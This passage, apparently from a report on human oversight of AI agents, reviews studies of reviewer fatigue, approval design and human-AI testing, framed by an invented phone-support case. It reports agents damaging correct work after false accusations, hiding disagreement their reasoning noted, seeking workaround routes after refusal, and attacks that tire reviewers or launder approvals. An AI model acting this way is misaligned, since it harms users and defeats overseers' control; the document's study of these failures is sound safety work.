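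The researchers also ran a version with people in the program's place. Participants changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements, and their first judgements showed no detectable change. The share of "more sad" judgements reached 55% in the last block when participants saw the program's answers but believed they came from a person, and also when they saw a person's answers but believed they came from an AI. Both the program's answers and the AI label therefore contributed to its influence.

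In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by an average of 25 points raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants believed it had influenced them less than an accurate algorithm had, though the two had equally large effects. Asking Ben whether the orchestrator influences him would therefore be a poor way to test for that influence.

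The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterward. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

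These experiments provide good evidence for each half of the loop. They don't show the repeated growth in the toy model, because nobody retrained the AI on the participants' changed judgements. The researchers also didn't measure how long the changes lasted.

### Agents that give in to wrong corrections

An AI agent can adopt a person's mistake without being trained on it. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which language models went along with false medical claims up to 100% of the time when users insisted on them. AI agents should do better because they can check claims with tools, but they often don't. Ana's orchestrator made a mistake that *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists as a type of failure, in which an agent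 trusts a user's report about a device when it could have run a check.

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, added plausible but wrong suggestions to requests from six existing tests. In *τ²-Bench*, for instance, a customer might believe that upgrading to business class would solve her problem, but would accept the agent's advice if it disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8's score on that test fell from 89.2 to 79.2, and GPT-5.5's from 89.1 to 68.8. The largest relative drop in any test was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks. In telecom support, scores fell by less than 4% for two of the three Gemini models, but by 29% for the third.

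In the *τ²-Bench* runs, the Gemini models' written reasoning identified the flaw 92% of the time on average, but in 23% to 34% of those cases, depending on the model, the agent never told the customer that it disagreed. A general warning about misleading suggestions reduced the drop from 26.5% to 7.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only from 25.9% to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Whether an agent gives in also depends on how the person disagrees. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues tested eight models on questions about company finances in *The Price of Agreement* (2026). When the user merely rejected an answer, accuracy usually fell slightly or moderately, and GPT-5.2's did not fall. When the user proposed a specific wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on one test fell from 87% to 45%.

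Information about the user's preferences often reduced accuracy more than open disagreement did. When researchers wrote preferences that conflicted with the correct answers and added them to the request, GPT-5.2's score on the same test fell from 87% to 49% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. When the models instead received the preferences from a memory tool, they scored 79% and 39%, respectively. Stored feedback can therefore distort an answer even if nobody disputes that answer.

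*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how agents respond to false feedback about finished work. In each of its 365 tasks, the agent started from work known to be correct, and then received a false claim that it had caused a problem. The agent had evidence in favour of the work but couldn't check the claim, so it should have left the work alone and asked for more evidence. Across 14 models, the share of runs in which the agent damaged the work ranged from 12.5%, for Claude Sonnet 5, to 60%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 48%.

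In one run, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed the setting for secure connections and that it had no replacement, but deleted the setting anyway. Stronger models often did damage after citing the evidence against doing so, whereas weaker ones mostly accepted the claimed cause of the fault first. The rate of damage also depended on the surrounding software. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27% of runs with one set of tools and 43% with another.

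Agents can also give in to a user's demands gradually. *TurnFlow* (2026) describes agents that first recognised they couldn't do what a user wanted, then accepted larger and larger demands until they produced a plan for doing it. When they received the same facts and demands in a single message, they were more likely to refuse or suggest something feasible.

In the tests by Wu, Mao and their colleagues, the person's suggestion or accusation is always wrong, so an agent that ignored people completely would do very well. Ana's second message, that she had looked at the wrong switch, was correct, and an orchestrator that had learned to resist her would have done worse. A useful test would include both true and false corrections, so that an agent could pass only by checking whether each one was true.

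### Can both sides improve?

In a helpful loop, the AI adapts to the person, the person learns from the AI, and both get better at the task. There is much less evidence for this kind of loop, because the studies described here mostly let only one side adapt. In the moving-dots experiment by Glickman and Sharot, working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a longer follow-up, participants' error fell by 3.6 points and they kept improving from block to block. They answered before seeing the algorithm's answers, so they had learned and weren't just copying. But the algorithm was fixed. In PRELUDE, the agent adapted, but the simulated user's preferences stayed the same.

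Fewer corrections over time don't prove that a feedback loop is helpful. If Ben makes fewer edits, the orchestrator may have learned what he needs, or he may have become used to its mistakes. The company can tell the difference only by comparing his decisions with evidence from outside the loop, such as whether customers used data that their plans didn't cover. Ben and the orchestrator are more likely to improve together if they learn from those results as well as from each other.

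### Controls on the loop

Customers' later data use can also serve as an independent check. Each month, the company could take a random sample of approved packs, find out how many were needless, and correct both Ben and the orchestrator. A second AI agent can also check actions before they happen. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) reports that having a reviewer agent check tool calls raised average success on *τ²-Bench* from 48.7% to 55.8%. But a reviewer that learned from Ben's approvals could share his bias, so it could not replace the monthly sample.

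Mao and colleagues tested three controls on two models to stop wrong corrections from damaging finished work. Without controls, agents did damage in 42% of runs. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent reversed verified work cut this to 13%. A software gate that blocked irreversible changes until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again cut it to 12%, and a version that operated only when the agent seemed to be giving in cut it to 11%. Every accusation in the test was false, so the results don't show how often these controls would delay a necessary repair. A user who is sincerely mistaken might also confirm again, which would let the damaging change through the gate.

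The company can have Ben record a first judgement before he sees the orchestrator's recommendation. It could then see whether his own judgements are drifting and compare them with what happened to the customers. He could do this for a small random share of requests to save time, and the practice might also help him keep his reviewing skills. It won't stop him from absorbing the orchestrator's bias, because the participants in the faces experiment also judged first and their judgements still changed.

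Stored preferences should have an expiry date and a note of the situation they came from. If Ana wanted the quickest fix while she was stranded at an airport, that is weak evidence of what she will want when she calls about her home broadband a year later. When a preference expires, the orchestrator can ask her whether it still applies. The results from Zhao and colleagues are a reason to be careful with old preferences, but the study didn't test expiry, so the company would have to choose the period by trial. Facts that can change in seconds, such as whether roaming is on, shouldn't go into long-term memory.

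Finally, the company needs a record of whose feedback changed what. For Ana's complaint, the record might contain her words, the lesson someone drew from them, the instruction they changed, the person who approved the change and the date of the next review. If the new instruction turns out to harm other customers, the company can find and remove it. The company could also use the record to check whether 50 apparently separate corrections all came from Ben, who had seen the orchestrator's recommendation each time. If the company used the feedback in training, deleting the entry won't undo its effect on the model, so the company also needs to keep the training examples and an earlier version of the model.

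## Designing approvals that people can carry out

In the invented case, the approval gate held the €40 purchase until Ben allowed it, as designed. But the request gave no sign of the mistake and Ben spent eight seconds on it, so the gate delayed the purchase without giving anyone a real chance to prevent it.

### What a reviewer needs

Ben's approval means something only if he has information, time, competence and the power to refuse.

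*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information someone needs to judge an agent's action may be outside the action itself. In Ana's case, it was in the chat and in the terms of her plan. Coding agents create the same problem when they ask permission to run "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). The command looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the file contains.

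Ben also needs enough time to read this information, and enough knowledge of phones and plans to see why an unchecked switch matters.

A reject button isn't enough if the company judges Ben by how many requests he clears or pays him a bonus on packs sold, because each refusal then hurts his evaluation or his pay. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend dropping such targets and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval. A refusal also has to rule out workarounds, because agents tend to look for another route when someone denies them permission, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. If Ben refuses a €40 pack, the orchestrator shouldn't be able to sell Ana two €20 packs instead.

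### Why reviewers stop looking

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. They are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. When a system is nearly always right, checks rarely find errors, so people check less carefully.

As Mitchell and colleagues summarise Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the more an automated system does, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. This leaves the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most. Suppose Ben used to diagnose phones himself, but the orchestrator now does it. He gets less practice each month, yet the company relies on him to spot wrong diagnoses.

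Loss of attention and loss of skill need different remedies. Ben's attention may drop within an afternoon and recover after a break. But if he has forgotten how roaming works, he needs to go back to diagnosing some phones himself.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some direct evidence that vigilance falls. In the test it describes, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

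Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% was measured across different people. Even so, a system is probably unsafe if it depends on someone reading the fiftieth prompt as carefully as the first.

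The automated check suits commands whose text reveals the danger. It would have helped Ana only if it could also have read her plan or questioned her answer about the switch.

### When reviewing less catches more

In another invented example, Ben receives 200 requests a day, and four of them are wrong. If he reviews all 200, he catches 30% of the errors, so on average 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 get through. If the company sends him only the 40 riskiest requests, which contain three of the errors, he catches 70% of those. On average 0.9 of the three get through, plus the one he never saw, for a total of 1.9.

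The extra time could plausibly explain his better results. At eight seconds each, 200 requests take him just under 27 minutes. In the same time, he could spend 40 seconds on each of 40 requests.

The example assumes that the company can pick out risky requests, that Ben does better with fewer of them, and that all errors are equally harmful. It also ignores requests that he refuses by mistake. If he reviews $k$ of the four errors and catches a share $s$ of them, the shorter queue is better only when

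$$k s > 4 \times 0.3 = 1.2.$$

| What Ben reviews | Errors among them | Share he catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 requests | 4 | 30% | 2.8 |
| The 40 riskiest | 3 | 70% | 1.9 |
| The 40 riskiest, but he is no more careful | 3 | 30% | 3.1 |
| 40 poorly chosen requests | 1 | 70% | 3.3 |

With three errors in the shorter queue, Ben has to catch more than 40% of them for the change to help. Reviewing everything can still be better if the error he never sees is expensive. If the other three cost €40 each, reviewing everything becomes cheaper once the fourth costs more than €160. A good ranking would put the request with that error near the top. Ranking by price alone would probably miss Ana's €40 pack, but a ranking that also flagged unchecked customer reports would catch it.

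The other 160 requests would go through without Ben's review. The company would have to approve them in advance through a written rule that ordinary code enforces. It would also have to keep checking random samples of them to find out what the ranking misses.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions to check can make the system less safe, and the system is safest when some actions are not sent for review. But the study had no human subjects, so its conclusion depends on its assumption about fatigue, much as Ben's example does.

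An experiment with real people gives less support for shortening the approval queue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. Another group reviewed only ten, selected by a model, which included all seven that overstepped. The first group blocked 59.6% of the seven and the second blocked 53.9%, so the shorter queue brought no visible improvement.

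The session took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire. Some may also have welcomed the extra actions. In the group that saw everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which looks more like a preference than an oversight. The company should measure whether Ben catches more with a shorter queue before it relies on the 70%.

A third group in the experiment set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overstepping actions that came back to them, and the group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who reviewed everything. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Their preference for "ask"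 is still informative, because Ben's queue won't get any shorter if that is his only rule.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Most data on everyday supervision comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

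Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interventions as small, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Part of the increase may also arise because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step, so they have to interrupt it. Interruptions also don't always reflect careful supervision. By Claude's own classification, users supplied missing context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help.

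The logs come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. Most seriously, the logs record interruptions but not the mistakes nobody noticed, so they can't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 196 of the 200 requests in Ben's invented queue, or 98%.

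*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent logs from almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used several coding agents. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back on the agent's output by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. They therefore objected to finished work about ten times as often as they stopped work in progress. A language model classified the pushback, and the developers may be unusually engaged because they chose to share their sessions publicly.

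Users also kept more of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, with 65% of its lines surviving into the saved version, compared with 56% when the person and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work may have been better or the users may have looked less closely. Less careful review would be worrying because code from those sessions introduced roughly 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves.

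Other studies help explain why people approve so readily. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what the action would do.

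Quick approvals from Ben would therefore be weak evidence that he trusts the orchestrator, and the orchestrator shouldn't use them to decide which requests he no longer needs to see.

### Do agents wear out the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents and their prolonged use both weaken oversight. A person has to pursue her own goal while following a fast stream of plans, tool calls and messages, on a screen arranged around the agent's output. Over time, she does less of the work herself and loses the knowledge needed to catch mistakes.

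Training on people's approvals could make this worse, because agents may learn to write the confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people approve.

This is a position paper with no new data. The claim about design has reasonable support, since it fits the testers' falling refusal rate and the reports of prompts that hide an action's effects. The claim about long use has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss in other fields, developers' accounts of their own boredom, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with AI is quite different from supervising an agent. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and measure how many errors they catch.

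One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents ask people to authorise actions in a plan that is already running, whereas search engines return results for them to judge. This difference makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it.

Experienced users of Claude Code may already be adapting by monitoring selectively. Anthropic argues that people don't have to approve every action, provided they can intervene when it matters. The disagreement is therefore about whether someone who isn't checking each step will still notice when to intervene. The rise in interruptions gives some reason to think so, but experienced users may also take on riskier work, and could interrupt more often while missing more mistakes. To settle the question, researchers would need to know what share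 of harmful actions people stopped.

Even if selective monitoring works for programmers, who can watch the agent work on a project they know, it wouldn't help Ben much. He sees one finished request at a time, about a stranger's phone, and has no conversation to monitor.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and people rarely study them closely. They also recommend regular breaks, rotation between tasks and periods of unassisted work. These measures don't depend on people noticing when they are tired.

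### Approving an action, a plan or a result

A person can approve each action, review the whole plan before work starts, or check the result afterwards. The last column of the table below applies these options to the invented case of Ana.

| What the person reviews | When it works best | What she may miss | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | The action is costly or hard to undo | Mistakes in the reasoning that led to it | Ben sees a €40 pack and no sign of the wrong switch |
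| The plan | The task has many steps, and their order reveals a gap | Anything that changes once work starts | Ben could notice that no step checks the switch or the plan's terms |
| The result | Someone can test it and reverse it | Harm done before the check | Ana gets a refund, but only after she has paid |

Claude Code lets users review plans through a feature called Plan Mode. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* presents it as a response to repeated prompts, which users sometimes tune out. According to Anthropic, users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, although many rejections may reflect a different preference rather than a mistake the user found.

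*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), presented at the CAIS conference on agentic systems, studied how people review plans. Thirteen volunteers from one industrial research lab each repaired eight flawed plans for questions that needed several AI agents. The plans appeared as diagrams in which each box was a subtask for one agent. In one session, participants could edit boxes by hand or ask a language model to rewrite the whole plan. In the other, they could also have it rewrite a selected part, or merge and split boxes.

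Ten of the 13 participants inspected and cleaned up the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to edit. The researchers had expected the extra features to produce better plans, but participants made slightly better ones without them. Automatic merging and splitting did reduce mental effort, but checking that a change still fitted the rest of the plan was difficult.

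Participants also checked less as the sessions went on, at first examining intermediate results carefully and later accepting plausible-looking ones without verification. They did this even though they were heavy users of language models and rated their own checking habits well above the middle of the scale. Moving approval from actions to plans evidently doesn't remove fatigue.

According to its conference listing, the paper by He and colleagues shows that people can supervise plans effectively, "rather than only verifying final outputs". The study can't show that supervising plans works better than only approving actions or checking results, because both sessions used plan editors. It was also small and drew on a single lab.

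A separate benchmark in the same work gives a reason to review a plan again after changing it. When a language model rewrote only the selected part of a plan for a maths problem, the rest stayed intact, but the revised plans led to the right answer only 55% of the time, compared with 84% when the model rewrote the whole plan. The planner was an older model (GPT-4o in the main set-up), so newer ones may do better. Even so, if Ben asks the orchestrator to change one step, his approval should apply to the new plan only after he has seen it.

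People may also want to be consulted less often than Ben's gate or a full plan review would require. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred to check in at important milestones. For Ana's repair, a sensible milestone would be when the orchestrator stops trying free fixes and starts looking for a paid one. Ben could judge the diagnosis then, and ordinary code could still block the charge until he approved it.

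### What an approval request should contain

An agent's request should make its weak points easy to find. Here is a version that might have helped Ben, with all details invented.

| Part of the request | What Ben reads |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Add one roaming pack to Ana's line for €40 |
| Reason | Her mobile data doesn't work abroad |
| Evidence | She reports that roaming is on. Nobody has checked |
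| Still unknown | Whether her plan already covers this country |
| Cheaper options | Read the plan's terms, or ask her for a screenshot |
| If this is wrong | She pays €40 for nothing. Refundable within 14 days |
| Valid until | Ten minutes from now, or any change to her phone or account |
| Choices | Approve, refuse, send back for more work, or ask Ana |

Seeing this, Ben would probably send the request back within seconds. Better still, code could automatically return the request to the orchestrator because nobody had read the plan's terms, leaving Ben to focus on questions that need judgement.

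The line about refunds follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* to show people whether they can undo an action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, recommends previewing what an action will change and providing a way to reverse it. Some commercial software already offers choices beyond yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon system that can hand an action back to a person, who can change the action's details or add context before it runs.

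The software should take the price and product from company records, because the orchestrator's summary could be mistaken or manipulated. The Singapore document describes Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. The software should also compare the final action with the one Ben approved and stop the action if anything differs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a person approves isn't the one that runs.

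### Signs that approval has become routine

The clearest warning would be that Ben's review time keeps falling while his approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether he spends longer on complicated requests, whether he disagrees less often as the day goes on, and whether he still asks for more information when the stakes rise. A worrying result on any of these checks could have an innocent explanation, since he may have become faster or the orchestrator may have improved.

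The company could test Ben more directly by occasionally inserting a false request that cannot reach a real account and recording whether he refuses it. Out of 20 false requests, he would catch about six if he notices 30% of errors and about 14 if he notices 70%, so a few weeks of testing would show which figure in the queue example is closer to the truth. Some of the requests should resemble Ana's case, with a plausible diagnosis and one missing check, because an absurd charge would test only whether he reads the requests at all.

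This kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance. If the company uses review times to rank its supervisors, Ben can easily leave each request open for 40 seconds without reading it. When he starts missing planted errors, the company should first shorten his queue, give him a break or let him diagnose some phones himself.

The company will need records for any of this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. For each of Ben's decisions, the company should keep the request exactly as he saw it, how long he spent on it, anything he opened, any questions he asked, and the action that followed.

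## Testing the people and the AI together

The phone company could time Ben's reviews and plant false requests to see how carefully he checks, but this wouldn't show whether he and the orchestrator decide better together than either would alone. Testing the orchestrator by itself wouldn't show this either, because people affect what an AI is asked and what happens to its answer.

### Why the AI's own score isn't enough

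*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured this effect with 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Paid participants answered some questions alone and others while chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also gave every question directly to both models.

A model's accuracy on a question poorly predicted how well people did on it when they used that model. The correlation was about 0.45, compared with the around 0.9 expected if adding a person made no difference. A test of the AI alone assumes that someone pastes in the whole question and accepts the answer, which happened in only 34% of the real conversations. People using GPT-4o sometimes got questions wrong that it always answered correctly by itself. It had given the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations, often because the person had asked a related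 but vaguer question.

People also corrected some of the AI's mistakes, especially the weaker model's. GPT-4o's lead over Llama-3.1-8B was 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, but only 5 to 9 points when people used them. Both models are old and were tested on exam questions, so the exact figures won't apply to newer models or to customer service. But a company that chose between two models based on their solo scores could easily pay a lot for a difference its customers would hardly notice.

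### A test with three arms

A three-arm test measures the person alone, the AI alone, and both together. To test Ben's job, the company could collect old requests whose right answers it now knows and divide them at random into three groups. Supervisors would decide the first group without a recommendation, the orchestrator would decide the second alone, and supervisors would decide the third after seeing the orchestrator's recommendation.

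Suppose the supervisors are right 70% of the time, the orchestrator 80%, and the two together 76% (these results are invented). The AI has improved the supervisors' decisions by 6 points, and a test without the AI-alone arm would make this look like a success. But the team gain is

$$76\% - \max(70\%, 80\%) = -4 \text{ percentage points},$$

so the company would have got more right decisions by leaving the orchestrator to work alone. Chang and colleagues found the same order in mathematics with GPT-4o, where people using the model beat people alone but did worse than the model alone. It is also the average pattern in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined.

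The supervisors may be worth keeping even if the team gain is negative. Their remaining mistakes might cost little, while a few of the orchestrator's cost thousands. The company should therefore record the cost of each error and the time each arm takes, as well as the success rate.

It also needs a lot of requests. With 100 in each arm, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 76% is

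$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{100}} \approx 5.9 \text{ points},$$

so a 4-point loss could easily be chance. Each arm would need about 820 requests before a difference of that size fell outside the usual 95% margin. Using the same requests in every arm would reduce the number, provided that no supervisor sees a request twice.

The procedure in the joint arm matters too. Chang and colleagues had some participants answer each question before they could use the AI, while others could use it immediately. Having people answer first shows how their answers changed after they used the AI. They corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. But answering first may also change how people use the AI. If Ben will normally see the recommendation immediately, the company should test him that way.

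Ana's repair doesn't fit this design, because neither side could do it alone. The sensible comparison is with whatever the company offers now, such as a human support worker on the phone.

### Succeeding every time, or at least once

Suppose an AI agent succeeds in 80% of runs, and each run is independent. The chance that it succeeds four times in a row is $0.8^4$, or 41%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once in four attempts is $1 - 0.2^4$, or 99.8%. Researchers write the first measure as pass^k and the second as pass@k, where $k$ is the number of runs, and the two are easy to confuse.

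Pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer can when the code has tests. Ana gets one conversation, and a better run afterwards wouldn't undo her €40 charge. Her company should care more about pass^k, which shows whether customers with the same fault can all expect the same result.

In practice, some tasks are much harder than others. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$ and there are $N$ tasks, then

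$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has a pass^4 of 41%. An agent that always solves four tasks out of five and never solves the fifth has a pass^4 and a pass@4 of 80%. The two agents have the same single-run score, but the second agent's failures are much easier to find and fix.

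Real agents can be closer to the second kind. In a trial run on the airline exercise, Yang and Shi found that a single agent succeeded in 80.7% of runs. If every task had been equally hard, its chance of solving a task three times out of three would have been 53%, but it was 74.0%. Consistency also varies by field. Barres and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well in telecom and airline support on a single run, but its telecom score fell faster as they required more successes in a row.

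Repeating a run is harder with real people, because someone who has fixed a roaming problem once will remember how. The company would have to give the same task to several people instead. The results would then vary with the person as well as the AI, and that variation is useful to measure because the company's customers vary too.

### Measuring how the work was done

A success rate doesn't show whether the AI asked a good question or got lucky, so Wu and colleagues also scored the interaction itself in HAS-Bench. The right-hand column lists ways each measure can mislead.

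| Measure | What counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of questions | They are precise, necessary and not repeats | A good question can still get a false answer, as Ana's did |
| Use of feedback | The AI could act on the feedback and did | Obeying a wrong correction also counts |
| Justification of control requests | The AI asked at the right time, about an action that needed permission | It leaves out risky actions the AI took without asking |
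| Share of human steps | People's steps as a share of all steps | A wasted step counts as much as a useful one |

The first three scores leave out runs in which the relevant event didn't occur, so an agent that asked one excellent question in a hundred runs would get a perfect score for its questions. A fair report therefore also includes how often each event occurred. Wu and colleagues separately checked every action for safety, because an agent can do something unauthorised and still leave the records in an acceptable state.

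The share of steps taken by people is a poor measure of how collaborative a system is or how much work it saves. A low share can mean that the agent is efficient or that it should have asked for help, and a high share can mean that the person and the agent cooperate closely or that the person does all the work. In the research tasks, simulated people took 11% of the steps with Claude Sonnet 4, which never succeeded, and 20% with GPT-4.1, whose success rate rose from 13% alone to 67% with them. In bargaining, they took 94% of the steps with Claude Sonnet 4, which again never succeeded, and 52% with GPT-4.1, which improved from 7% to 33%.

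The share of human steps can also stay nearly the same while the results change substantially. When Wu and colleagues varied only the simulated person's personality, bargaining success rates differed by up to 63 percentage points, but the share of human steps differed by only about 4 points.

### Checking the simulated user

Most of these scores depend on a language model playing the person, and that model makes mistakes too. Barres and colleagues had two annotators read each of 200 conversations between a GPT-4.1 agent and a GPT-4.1 customer, checking whether the customer followed its instructions, used its tools correctly and conversed naturally. They found customer errors in 16% of telecom conversations, 40% in retail and 47% in airline support. Errors that made the task impossible occurred in 6%, 12% and 13% respectively.

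Barres and colleagues credit the lower error rate in telecom to the customer's tools. A simulated customer that can look up the state of its phone has less to make up. This seems plausible, although the sample had only 50 telecom conversations, three of which had serious errors. If serious errors still occurred in 6% of telecom conversations, no agent could score much above 94%. The newest models score 99%, which suggests the simulated customers in those tests are more reliable.

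Other simulator errors make a task easier. *UserProxyBench* (2026), a test that scores the simulated user separately from the agent, covers simulated users that reveal information too early, invent facts about their situation or end the conversation too soon. An agent can then pass without doing the intended task. UserProxyBench measures only whether the simulated user keeps to its instructions, and a simulated customer may do that perfectly without behaving anything like Ana.

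### Simulated customers compared with real people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first measured how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake this 9-point difference for progress. Changing the simulator also produced the only clear gain for Yang and Shi's multi-agent system.

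Seshadri and colleagues then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of the US participants' conversations. This figure isn't comparable with the 67% to 76% above, because people did only 18 of the tasks. These included three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent never solved with a simulated customer to those it always solved. The agent's average with simulated customers on these tasks was therefore 50%, only about 5 points higher than with the US participants.

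That small difference hides larger ones at particular levels. The researchers measured them with a calibration error,

$$E = \sum_{i} w_i\,|h_i - s_i|,$$

where $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. For US participants, $E$ was 15.1 points. On the tasks the agent had never solved in simulation, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. I suspect that the first of these differences is partly an artefact. The researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, so some of those with five failures were probably just unlucky and would have done better in new runs with the same simulator.

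The agent also succeeded more often with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of the time) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was larger for the Black speakers, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Ana's company could therefore get a reassuring average from simulation while its agent served some customers much worse than others.

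Simulation can lead developers to fix the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people, and judged who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, they attributed 49% of failures to the agent alone and 40% to the customer alone. With people, the figures were 24% and 62%. An agent that has to cope with people's misunderstandings needs different improvements from one that mainly needs to call its tools correctly.

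In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on the same 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but less often with four models that developers had trained specially to imitate users or human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues think these four were worse at following the role-play instructions, so a simulator that is harder for the agent isn't necessarily more realistic.

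Researchers describe the usual simulated customer as too cooperative. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of its messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of people's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for identification with just a name and postcode, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, in the same role, explained everything in full sentences and finished in three. People also complained when things went wrong, while simulators tended to suggest another approach.

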